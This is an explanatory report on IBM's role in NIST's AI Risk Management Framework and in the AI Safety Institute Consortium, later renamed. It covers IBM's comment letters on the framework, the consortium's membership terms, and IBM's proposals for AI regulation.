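# IBM, the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium and the AI Risk Management Framework

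## Background: NIST, its voluntary framework and IBM's policy group

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence. Late that year it set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. IBM, which sells computing and AI to other businesses, sent NIST comments on the framework, and in February 2024 it became one of the first members of a research consortium that NIST had created alongside the institute. Over the same years IBM published its own proposals for AI law, several of which draw on NIST's work. IBM is often described as wanting NIST standards in place of binding federal rules. Whether that is accurate depends partly on what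 NIST's guidance contains and what legal force it has.

### Why NIST's guidance does not bind companies

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards to give the country reliable weights and measures. NIST still keeps official time and sells the reference materials that laboratories use to check their instruments. It also writes cybersecurity guidance that companies use worldwide. NIST does not regulate AI, so it cannot license an AI product or fine the company that makes it, and a firm that ignores the AI Risk Management Framework breaks no law by doing so.

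NIST's guidance becomes binding when somebody with authority over an organization requires it, as has happened in cybersecurity through statute, contract and presidential order. Congress has made certain NIST security standards compulsory for federal agencies' own computer systems. The Defense Department writes a NIST publication on protecting sensitive information into its contracts, so a supplier that falls short can lose business or face a claim for breach. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to manage their cyber risks with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which remained voluntary for private companies.

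A legislature can also leave the guidance optional and reward those who follow it with a legal protection called a safe harbor. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it has substantially complied with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework.

Courts may come to treat guidance as a measure of reasonable care, even without any adoption. The law firm Crowell raised this possibility in a client alert, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, about a different NIST document, the draft Cyber AI Profile, which it said could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and plaintiffs. The AI RMF might become one too, though this is an analogy, and the alert concerned only cybersecurity.

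### What the AI RMF contains

Congress called for a voluntary framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST could not have made it compulsory. The agency issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023.

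The document defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It describes a trustworthy AI system as one that works accurately and reliably, does not endanger people, and withstands attacks and failures. People can find out how the system reaches its results and who is responsible for them. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which for NIST includes controlling harmful bias. The practical part of the document is the "core", a catalogue of things an organization should do or be able to show. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counts 72 of them. NIST sorts them under four functions. Suppose, for example, that an employer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants.

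*Govern* covers organization-wide policies and responsibilities, and it applies at every stage. Part of it is understanding, managing and documenting the legal requirements for the organization's AI. For the employer, these would include the laws against discrimination in hiring.

*Map* means establishing the context of a particular system. Here the employer would write down what the software is for, where in the hiring process it will be used, and what laws and expectations apply in that setting.

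Under *measure*, the organization tests the system for the risks it has mapped. One task is to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The employer might compare how often the software recommends men and women with similar qualifications.

In the *Manage* function, the organization acts on what it has found. It must decide, among other things, whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead.

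NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear. If the employer finds that its software favors men by a wide margin, the framework doesn't set the margin at which it must stop using the software. NIST advises organizations to follow the limits in existing law or professional rules, and to define a reasonable tolerance where there are none. So only discrimination law or the employer's own judgment would stop it. This matters for the claim about IBM because NIST designed the AI RMF as a method for finding and handling risks alongside binding rules. A legislator who wanted it to replace those rules would have to add thresholds and somebody to enforce them.

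In 2023 NIST also saw no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and it warned that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. Laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. Measurement is also harder when one company develops a system and another deploys it. The two may measure risk differently, the developer may not disclose its methods, and the deployer may not realize that its use creates risks the developer never considered. NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility but does not specify who must do what. For a company like IBM, whose customers deploy what it develops, this raises practical questions about contracts and liability.

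Because the core is general, organizations adapt it through profiles, which apply the framework to particular situations. NIST (2025) distinguishes use-case profiles, such as one for hiring, from temporal profiles, which describe how an organization will move from its current way of managing AI risk to its intended one. Anyone may write a profile. NIST's best-known one is the Generative AI Profile of July 26, 2024, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. On April 7, 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

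### Where the framework stands now

NIST had planned a formal review of the AI RMF by 2028, but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 brought a revision forward by directing NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Diversity is the most visible of these subjects in the framework's core, where one category under *govern* covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that handles AI risk. The instruction did not change the four functions or the framework's voluntary character.

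In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) of the framework still described the revised version as in progress. Version 1.0 therefore remains the current text for companies and lawmakers. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a May 2026 entry in an international register of AI policies, describes the framework as voluntary and non-binding, as NIST did at the start.

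### The institute and the consortium

In the autumn of 2023 the Biden administration began to address the measurement gap that NIST had acknowledged. On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. According to NIST (2023), its assignments under the order included a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, guidance on watermarking and on authenticating human-made content, benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems. On November 1 the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at an international summit on AI safety in Britain. The next day NIST invited outside organizations to join a consortium that would support the institute.

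The AI Safety Institute is a government office within NIST whose staff evaluate AI models, write guidelines and deal with other governments. The AI Safety Institute Consortium consists of outside organizations, including IBM, that each sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST and contribute expertise, data, models or facilities to joint projects. NIST called the consortium a "core element" of the institute when it launched them, but joining did not make a company part of a government office or enter its models for official testing. The institute arranged testing separately with individual developers, and signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

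The AI RMF predates both the institute and the consortium, and a different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, leads the work on it. A company can support the framework, join the consortium or cooperate with the institute without doing the other two.

The framework and the institute also rest on different legal foundations. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. This did not affect the framework, because it rested on the act of 2020. Even the Generative AI Profile, which NIST had written on Biden's instructions, stayed in use. The institute was more vulnerable because the executive branch had created it without a statute and could reshape or close it without one.

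In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and became, in the department's words, "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and collaborative research. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, treated the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. SSTI, which follows science and technology policy, reported that the department had also adjusted the center's priorities. The center continued to evaluate models, and NIST lists assessments in 2026 of systems from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. But it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of foreign adversaries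 and represents US interests abroad against regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

Most documents from 2025 and much of 2026 use the name CAISI, which is already out of date. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order did not change existing legal definitions, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*. It covers websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and gives the new term the meaning "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By November the office had a third name, which is the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The office still works with developers through voluntary agreements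 and standards.

The new vocabulary is not yet used everywhere. NIST's topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title. The consortium changed its name to the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, before the order.

### Who speaks for IBM

IBM sells software, consulting, cloud services and mainframe computers, mostly to companies and governments. In May 2023 it announced watsonx, a platform on which business customers can build and run AI models, including IBM's own Granite models. A bank that uses watsonx to answer customers' questions is therefore deploying a system that IBM at least partly developed. In its policy papers, IBM calls the developer of a system the "provider" and the company that deploys it the "owner". IBM has an interest in how the law divides duties between the two.

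IBM has a second commercial interest here, because since late 2023 it has sold software that helps customers document their AI systems and monitor them for risk. Widespread use of a framework like NIST's creates demand for such products, whether the law requires it or companies adopt it voluntarily. IBM could therefore profit from binding rules as well as voluntary ones, so its commercial interest alone does not show which it wants. Nor is that interest evidence that its policy views are insincere.

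IBM's proposals for legislation come mainly from the IBM Policy Lab, which the company launched in January 2020 to publish its ideas on technology law. One of the Lab's first papers introduced "precision regulation", the idea that governments should regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk and leave the underlying technology alone.

IBM's AI Ethics Board is an internal committee that sets the company's principles for AI and reviews its products and projects against them. The board's work is evidence of how IBM runs itself, but the Policy Lab's papers, the company's letters to government and its testimony to Congress are better evidence of the laws IBM wants.

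Christina Montgomery, a lawyer by training, was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and co-chaired its AI Ethics Board with the computer scientist Francesca Rossi. She signed or delivered several of the documents essential to any account of IBM's position. In 2022 the Commerce Department appointed her to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that Congress had created in the 2020 act that also called for the AI RMF. On May 16, 2023, she testified on AI regulation before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

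## What IBM's membership in the consortium involves

Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium on February 8, 2024, with more than 200 members. IBM was on NIST's inaugural list, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The list also included Wells Fargo, the New York Public Library, the Free Software Foundation and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. NIST wanted the members to help with the tasks President Biden's executive order had given it. Raimondo told reporters that the institute's work could not be "done in a bubble separate from industry," according to FedScoop's *Commerce launches AI safety consortium with more than 200 stakeholders*.

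IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, welcomed the launch and predicted that the institute would play a critical role in ensuring that people use American AI responsibly and in ways the public can trust. He said IBM would support it "through our AI technology and expertise" and praised the administration for making responsible AI a national priority. In the version of his statement printed in PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government's Consortium on Safety*, Krishna did not mention regulation or name any technology that IBM would supply.

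NIST was only mildly selective in admitting members. In 2023 Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, described the consortium as open to all organizations interested in AI safety that could contribute to the work. NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the consortium had a little over 290 members by December 2024. The gap doesn't show how many applicants NIST rejected, because some organizations may have lost interest or disliked the contract. Applicants had to show that they had something to contribute, which IBM, with its large research division, would have done easily. They did not have to show that their own AI was safe, so IBM's admission was not a judgment of its products.

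### The terms of the agreement

NIST published a template of the CRADA that members sign, which shows the standard terms. IBM's signed copy may differ in places.

Under the template, a member pays $1,000 a year, which might matter to a small nonprofit but not to IBM. If 290 members all paid the full fee, the total would be $290,000 a year. That would not fund much research, so the consortium has to rely on members' in-kind contributions.

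Members must therefore also contribute intellectually to the research, and for a large company this is the main demand of joining. On its current page for applicants, NIST lists the kinds of expertise it wants, including testing methods, security vulnerabilities, data documentation and economic analysis. It also hopes members will provide models, data, computing infrastructure and rooms for workshops. But NIST invites organizations to contribute "expertise, products, data, and/or models," so IBM could send researchers to work on a testing method without handing over one of its Granite models.

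The original consortium had five working groups. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, an account of a gathering in December 2024, gives their subjects as:

- managing the risks of generative AI
- synthetic content, meaning text, images and other material that AI produces
- evaluations of AI models
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
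- the safety and security of models

Some of this work directly concerned the AI RMF. NIST said in its 2023 FAQs that the consortium would help put the framework into operation and address the problems listed in the framework's roadmap, NIST's plan for further work. At the 2024 meeting, members presented findings on a voluntary template that organizations could use to report how they manage risk under the Generative AI Profile.

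NIST has final authority over the consortium's work. IBM can argue for a particular way of measuring bias, for example, but it cannot force NIST to adopt that method or stop it from choosing another. IBM's influence depends on how useful its staff and evidence are, and on how much effort other members put in.

The template also contains rules for handling proprietary information, while the results of the joint research go into the public domain. If IBM brought unpublished test data to a working group, those rules would apply to the data, but IBM's competitors could freely use the testing method the group developed with it. This arrangement suits a company that wants common methods across the industry better than one that hopes to own them.

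The consortium agreement does not cover national-security testing of specific models. The institute's separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

A member can leave on 30 days' notice. Otherwise, the agreement runs until January 2029, five years after the consortium began its work.

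These obligations are light. IBM does not have to submit its models for testing or follow the AI RMF in its own business. It could help design the voluntary reporting template without ever completing one. It also cannot present membership as a certification, because NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium," according to a statement the agency now gives members to use.

Membership is also poor evidence about the laws IBM wants. A company could sign this contract whether it hoped to avoid binding rules or wanted Congress to pass them. The inaugural members included trade associations for the software industry, but also the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for stronger privacy law. These members had agreed to work on measurement. Legislators who want to write enforceable limits need reliable tests, as do companies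 that want to show that limits are unnecessary.

### What IBM has contributed

NIST's announcements and membership lists do not identify IBM's working groups, the employees it assigned or anything it contributed. The most specific record of IBM's participation is the Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's AI Roundtable*, from the consortium's launch. It places an IBM representative at a discussion that Raimondo led, along with people from Amazon, Microsoft, Pfizer and several other members. They talked about the need to evaluate AI models, explain good safety practice and make different countries' approaches compatible. The department did not name IBM's representative or attribute any remarks to the company.

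The lack of detail extends beyond IBM. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had been unclear what the consortium was doing, because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST did publish its account of the December 2024 meeting, so this is slightly overstated. According to the account, members presented the reporting template, along with work on evaluating whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and on safeguards against deliberate misuse. But NIST attributed this work to the consortium without naming the companies behind it.

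Several of the consortium's rules make it hard to see who did what. NIST requires each organization's CRADA to name everyone who takes part, including people who help only informally or never deal with NIST. NIST should therefore have the names of IBM's team, but it does not publish them with the membership list. Only members receive the complete list of current activities, with their goals and outcomes. Protection for proprietary information is another reason not to describe particular contributions in public, and joint results do not show how members divided the work.

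This fits poorly with NIST's promise in 2023 that the work would be "open and transparent." It also means that the lack of information about IBM proves little, since NIST's public material would look much the same whether the company had put a dozen researchers into the working groups or done almost nothing.

### How the consortium changed under the Trump administration

The first reported change to the agreement came in March 2025. Genevieve Smith, who directs a responsible-AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in an opinion article, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (2025), citing the magazine Wired. She wrote that NIST removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told scientists working with the institute to prioritize reducing "ideological bias." The earlier agreement, she wrote, had encouraged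 researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs.

Smith strongly opposed the change, and her account is second-hand. Other evidence is consistent with her account but does not confirm the details. In April 2025, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. NIST's current list of desired expertise includes governance, security and explainability, but not safety, fairness or responsible AI. The list does not show when NIST dropped those terms, or whether it dropped them all at once.

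If the report is right, NIST deleted "responsible AI" from its agreement with members about a year after Krishna praised the government for making responsible AI a national priority. Smith does not discuss how IBM or any other member responded.

A larger and better documented change followed on May 29, 2026, when NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. The White House's AI Action Plan had called for the consortium to develop a measurement science that would promote AI development. NIST said that some earlier work would continue, but it added aims such as encouraging the adoption of AI and promoting the use of American systems. It also replaced the five working groups with six task groups:

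- One group prepares "zero drafts," preliminary versions of standards for testing and evaluating AI systems, which NIST will submit to the private-sector process that produces formal standards.
- Another develops tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for use in a NIST program called ARIA.
- A group on evaluation methods looks for gaps and unanswered questions in the science of testing AI.
- The BENGAL group works with IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, on weaknesses of large language models such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. Its goal is to let intelligence analysts use these models with confidence.
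- The documentation group writes standard templates for describing datasets, models, whole AI systems and the tests that people run on them.
- The group on chemical and biological security restarts work from the original consortium.

Despite its new name, the consortium still focuses on evaluation and still works on risk and on dangerous biological and chemical uses. Red-teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups, although authenticating digital content is still a possible research subject, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*. PolicyRisk's summary of the official notice also mentions health care, energy, agriculture and law enforcement.

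Two of the new groups are relevant to IBM's business. IBM has a commercial interest in what a standard template contains because of its documentation software. The zero drafts may matter more in the long run, because members can shape a standard before it goes to the bodies that will finish it, and legislators or customers may later adopt the result. NIST has not disclosed whether IBM belongs to either group.

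The original members did not have to apply again after the reorganization, but NIST said in its announcement that they "must sign an amendment" accepting the changes. In the official notice, NIST (2026) wrote only that existing members "may be asked" to sign. By late July the agency had sent draft amendments to every original member whose agreement was still active, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and it expected work to resume in earnest in August.

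The amendment limits what a member can say about the consortium in public. NIST supplies a short statement into which the member inserts its name. The member may say that it is collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science for the "innovative and secure development and use of AI," and must add that NIST neither evaluates commercial products in the consortium nor endorses any that it uses. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, but must send NIST a draft of anything else they want to publish, such as an opinion article, for clearance. NIST warned that it would take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the agreed wording.

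Consortium members were probably already using standard wording at the launch in 2024, when an Amazon executive, David Zapolsky, described his company's part in nearly the same language. The purpose he gave was to promote "development of trustworthy AI and its responsible use." The wording has since changed to refer to innovation and security instead.

Under these limits, IBM would now need NIST's approval to make an enthusiastic statement about the consortium like the one Krishna made about the institute in 2024. The limits apply only to statements about the consortium, so IBM can still publish legislative proposals or criticize a bill. If IBM has signed the amendment, its failure to describe its work in the consortium is not evidence that it has lost interest.

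### Whether IBM is still a member

IBM is on the current membership list, which NIST updated on October 20, 2026. The list does not show which of the original members have signed the amendment, so it doesn't establish whether IBM has.

The list has about 190 entries, roughly 100 fewer than the membership NIST reported in December 2024, even though it includes organizations that were not among the first members, such as Boeing, Oracle and SpaceXAI. Accenture, EqualAI and Pfizer, which attended Raimondo's roundtable with IBM, are missing, as are Databricks, Hugging Face and Stanford. NIST has evidently removed many names, and a plausible reason is that those organizations did not accept the new terms. If so, IBM's presence on the list would suggest that it accepted them. But some members may have left before the amendment existed, and NIST may have kept others on the list while it waited for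 their signatures. IBM has probably signed, but only the company or NIST could confirm it.

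## What IBM asked of the NIST framework and what it got

IBM's work in the consortium is hard to trace, but its advice on the AI RMF is public. The company wrote to NIST twice while the agency was developing the framework, in September 2021 and April 2022, and its second letter asked for four main changes. In the final text of January 2023, NIST defined risk much as IBM wanted and distinguished developers from deployers, though it didn't use IBM's names for them. It kept society-wide risks, which IBM had wanted to leave out, and its four functions, which IBM had wanted to simplify.

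### The 2021 letter

NIST began the project with a 12-question request for information. IBM (2021) submitted its response on September 7, signed by Christina Montgomery and Francesca Rossi. Its main advice was that NIST should first establish how organizations can assess risk at different points in an AI system's development, and only later turn to technical questions such as explainability.

IBM argued that many of the most serious risks depend on how people use a system. It described many of its own AI products as general-purpose tools that customers in many industries train with their own data. The developer may not recognize a risk that appears only after a customer has adapted the tool. This argument suits IBM because it leaves much of the work of managing risk to the customer. It is also correct about what a developer can know, and NIST acknowledged in the final framework that developers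 often lack information about how others may use their systems.

IBM also offered NIST its own method, the AI FactSheet, a collection of facts about how an AI model or service was created and deployed. A FactSheet might give the model's purpose, measurements of its data and the steps its developers took. IBM attached a paper on how to create one and suggested that NIST borrow the procedure, which makes an organization decide what information matters for a given model and what to measure. The core of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* does not mention FactSheets, but it calls for much of the same information, including a system's intended purpose, the limits of its knowledge and the data and metrics used in testing. Organizations can record this information in any format.

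NIST had also asked whether the framework should cover governance. IBM said it should, provided that "governance" meant best practices and recommendations and not "formal regulatory oversight and enforcement." It wanted the word to cover only how organizations test, monitor and defend their measures for fairness, transparency and accountability. The *govern* function in the final text is wider and also covers staff training, workforce diversity and the responsibilities of senior executives, but all of this is internal management, as IBM wished.

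IBM made this request about the contents of a voluntary document, and in 2021 it also supported some binding requirements. Elsewhere in the letter, it repeated a Policy Lab proposal to require bias testing of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement. Companies would have to document their assessments in detail and make them auditable. IBM also praised "soft law," meaning guidance and standards without the force of legislation, and gave the Federal Reserve's guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models as an effective example.

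### Adding magnitude to the definition of risk

NIST released its initial draft on March 17, 2022. IBM (2022) replied on April 22 in a letter from Chris Padilla, its vice president for government and regulatory affairs. IBM thought the draft was "very much on the right trajectory" and suggested specific improvements.

In that draft, NIST described risk as the extent to which a potential event negatively influences a person, organization or other entity. It said risk was typically a function of "the adverse impacts that could arise" and the likelihood that they would. IBM wanted NIST to put "magnitude" or "degree of" before "adverse impacts," because the severity of a harm matters as well as its likelihood.

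Suppose that an online shop uses AI to recommend products and a lender uses it to screen loan applications. Each system has a 1 percent chance of harming a customer every time it runs. A bad recommendation costs the customer $2 on average, and a wrongly refused loan costs $5,000. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, then:

- The shop's system has a risk of 0.01 × $2 = $0.02 per use.
- The lender's system has a risk of 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 per use.

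Over 10,000 uses, each system harms about 100 people. The shop's system causes $200 of harm in total, and the lender's causes $500,000. Ranking them only by the likelihood of harm would put them level, although the lender's system carries 2,500 times the risk.

NIST made the change in its second draft, on August 18, 2022. The draft defined risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and "the magnitude (or degree) of the consequences." The final version removes the parentheses but is otherwise almost the same, and it includes both words that IBM had suggested.

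The example multiplies the two quantities, but NIST does not tell organizations to do so, and the choice of method matters for rare disasters. Multiplication also gives a risk of $50 per use for a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $50 million in harm, but many people would consider that system more dangerous than the lender's. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, asked NIST to put more emphasis on such risks. In the final text, NIST says that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage them.

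The timing is consistent with IBM having caused the change to the definition but doesn't prove it. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about 90 submissions, and several besides IBM's dealt with the definition. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI 2022), a trade association, complained that NIST sometimes confused "risk" with "impact." Dadfarnia, an individual commenter, pointed out that NIST had defined risk as something negative and then said that some risks could be positive. NIST may also have taken the wording from a federal circular on managing information and an international risk-management standard, both of which it cited beside its new definition.

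The change was also fairly small, because IBM's suggestion removed an ambiguity from an idea that NIST already had. *Comments on draft AI RMF* (Herrmann, 2022) had credited the initial draft with using both likelihood and consequences.

IBM does not appear in NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, so its written requests to the agency seem to have ended with the April letter. It may still have been represented by BSA, a software trade association that commented on the second draft and listed IBM as a member in a 2023 filing. NIST also held workshops and many small group meetings, where companies could make the same points without submitting written comments.

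### Separating providers from owners

In its initial draft, NIST grouped everyone with the most control over designing, developing, deploying or acquiring AI as "AI system stakeholders." A second group, "operators and evaluators," included researchers, auditors and expert users. IBM objected that the first group covered almost the whole supply chain, which made it hard to say who was accountable for what. The two groups also overlapped, since a private-sector researcher who designed a system could belong to both.

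IBM recommended its own terms, "provider" and "owner," and cited the Policy Lab's 2020 paper on precision regulation. If a bank buys a model to screen loan applications, the provider knows how it trained the model, while the bank, as owner, knows which applicants it will use the model on and what happens to those rejected. IBM accepted that the roles are not always this distinct, and wanted responsibility to follow what each company does, such as choosing the training data or configuring the system. A bank that retrained the model on its own records would therefore take on more responsibility.

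NIST dropped the stakeholder groups in the second draft. The final text sorts "AI actors" by task and describes design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring separately. It therefore distinguishes developers from deployers, as IBM wanted. It also uses the words "provider" and "owner", but not as a pair of defined roles.

The case for IBM's influence is weaker here than for the definition of risk. *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), by Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, also asked NIST to distinguish developers from deployers. The paper suggested further dividing developers into upstream developers, such as OpenAI with GPT-3, and downstream developers who build applications on those models. It also proposed arranging the groups by role or activity, which is closer to what NIST did than IBM's two labels. IBM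 had made a similar point in 2021, when it warned NIST against "artificial categories" and recommended describing real functions.

NIST distinguished these roles but did not divide the duties between them. Under the final framework, IBM and a customer would still have to agree by contract who tests an adapted model for bias, unless a law assigned that duty.

### Keeping society-wide risks in the framework

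IBM asked NIST to distinguish risks within an organization's "immediate purview of accountability" from broader risks to society, and to state that the broader risks were outside the AI RMF. IBM called the broader risks an important piece of the larger conversation about AI, but thought the framework would work better if it focused on observable risks from particular systems and assigned them to whoever could best deal with them.

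This argument has some merit. An employer can check whether its hiring software treats men and women differently, but it can't easily find out whether similar software at thousands of companies is shutting the same people out of work everywhere, and it could do little about that alone. However, if every company leaves that problem to others, none will check whether it contributes, and the total harm may be large even if each company's share is small.

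Other commenters asked for the opposite of what IBM wanted. Barrett and colleagues said the draft did not cover systemic and societal risks well enough, and suggested adding harms to society or the environment to NIST's chart of possible harms. They were also concerned about general-purpose models, because a single flaw in one could cause failures in many industries at once.

NIST moved away from IBM's position. The initial draft listed individuals, groups, communities, organizations, systems and processes as entities that could suffer harm. NIST had added society, the environment and the planet by the second draft, and kept them in version 1.0. In the core, NIST also tells organizations to describe a system's effects on society and to assess the environmental impact of training and managing models. Under the framework, a company can't simply declare these problems out of scope, though NIST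 doesn't expect one company to solve them.

### The structure of the core

IBM also found the core too complicated. It suggested organizing the material by the stages of design, development and deployment, as BSA had done in *Confronting Bias*, its 2021 framework for building trust in AI. IBM thought this was closer to how companies already manage risk and divide responsibility for it.

NIST's functions put a bias test under *measure*, whether a company runs it before or after launch. If the framework were organized by stages, a test before launch would go under development and a later one under deployment, probably with a different team responsible for each. Stages make it easier for a team to find its own tasks, while NIST's functions keep all the testing together, which helps an organization check whether it measures the same risk consistently over a system's life.

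NIST kept *govern*, *map*, *measure* and *manage*. It used the stages elsewhere to describe who does what, and it encouraged organizations to manage risk throughout a system's life. This may have satisfied supporters of the alternative. BSA praised the framework's "lifecycle approach" when it welcomed the final version. IBM had not insisted on replacing the core, since later in its letter it proposed the BSA framework only as a supplement.

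### Approval of the decision to set no thresholds

A risk threshold is a value that triggers a response, such as an error rate above which a company must stop using a system. NIST said in its initial draft that it would not prescribe any thresholds, and IBM agreed with this decision. NIST did not prescribe any in version 1.0 either, though it now used the term "risk tolerance."

IBM also endorsed, and quoted at length, NIST's statement about who should set risk thresholds, which listed system owners, organizations, industries and communities, "or regulators." IBM therefore agreed that NIST should not write the thresholds but accepted that a regulator might. In the final text, NIST replaced "regulators" with "policy makers" and wrote that their policies can influence an organization's tolerance for risk, which is weaker than the draft's statement that such policies should set thresholds. The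 final text still tells organizations to follow existing regulations.

Another sentence in the letter better supports the common description of IBM's position. IBM wrote that it "favors transparency over restrictions or overly prescriptive requirements" when it asked NIST to recommend that people know when they are dealing with AI and how the output of their interactions will be used. This shows that IBM preferred disclosure to tighter controls, but not that it preferred voluntary measures to law, because a legislature can make disclosure compulsory.

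### IBM's endorsement and its commercial interest

IBM endorsed the framework when it appeared in January 2023, although NIST had not accepted all of its advice. In a statement NIST published alongside those of other organizations, IBM said it was happy to have contributed and looked forward to helping NIST promote the framework as "best-in-class practices" for developers and deployers.

IBM promised to promote the framework but did not say it would adopt it. Some other companies were more specific about their own practice. Google said its governance program was aligned with NIST's approach, and Microsoft said it was already doing the kinds of impact assessment and testing that NIST recommended. The software company Workday called the framework a "concrete benchmark" for its own AI governance, and NIST's page links to a description of how Workday has used it. The page has only the statement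 and a video for IBM.

In 2021 IBM described its AI Ethics Board to NIST and said it was building privacy and security checks into product development. These internal controls resemble practices under *govern* and *manage*, but they predate the framework, so they are not evidence that IBM adopted it. In its 2022 letter IBM said it looked forward to contributing a profile, which would have been more concrete support than an endorsement.

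Endorsing the framework, like joining the consortium, is weak evidence of which laws an organization wants. The US Chamber of Commerce praised the framework, and so did the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against discrimination in housing and lending.

The promise to promote the framework also served IBM's business. Of the 18 outcomes NIST lists under *map*, 15 call for an organization to document something. Doing this by hand would be laborious for a company with dozens of AI systems, which helps IBM sell its documentation software. Credo AI, which helps organizations govern their AI, had a similar interest and said in its endorsement that guiding customers in adopting the framework was critical to its mission.

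IBM's argument for common standards does not depend on that software. In 2021 IBM told NIST that everyone involved needed "the same shared language" and that new technology spreads only if companies and their clients trust each other. It described customers who assemble a system from several vendors' tools, sometimes with an outside integrator. If each vendor means something different by "robustness" or "fairness," the customer can't compare their test results or tell which risks nobody has checked. Shared definitions would help that customer even if it bought nothing from IBM. They would also help IBM sell the same product to many customers without explaining its safeguards differently to each one.

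## How IBM's proposals combine NIST standards with binding rules

Shared definitions help customers compare products, but lawmakers can go further with a document like the AI RMF. They can pass no AI legislation and rely on companies to follow NIST's guidance. They can set legal duties and protect companies that follow the guidance, which is called a safe harbor. Or they can encourage companies to use the guidance until a law is passed. The common description of IBM's position fits only the first approach. IBM has proposed something close to that approach for bias testing, but it has also asked Congress to require disclosure and impact assessments and to pass a federal law that overrides the states' AI laws.

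### Precision regulation in 2020

The IBM Policy Lab set out precision regulation in January 2020, in a paper by its co-directors, Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc. They called principles for AI admirable but thought it was "past time to move from principles to policy."

Under IBM's proposal, a company would first assess how much harm its system could do, based on the intended use, how much the system does without human involvement, and how heavily people rely on the result. Software that suggests songs might need only a brief assessment, but a company whose software helps decide who gets a mortgage should assess it in depth and keep records that an auditor could check. IBM also wanted companies to appoint a lead AI ethics official, disclose what their systems are for, explain decisions with significant effects on people, and test for bias before and after release.

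IBM wanted the law to require disclosure from many companies, depending on how the AI was used. But it wrote that governments could encourage good bias testing "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements" if companies followed agreed definitions, best practices and global standards. NIST in the United States and CENELEC, a European standards body, would bring people together to develop these. Governments would then offer "various levels of liability safe harbor protections" to companies that adopted recognized standards and certified that they had done so.

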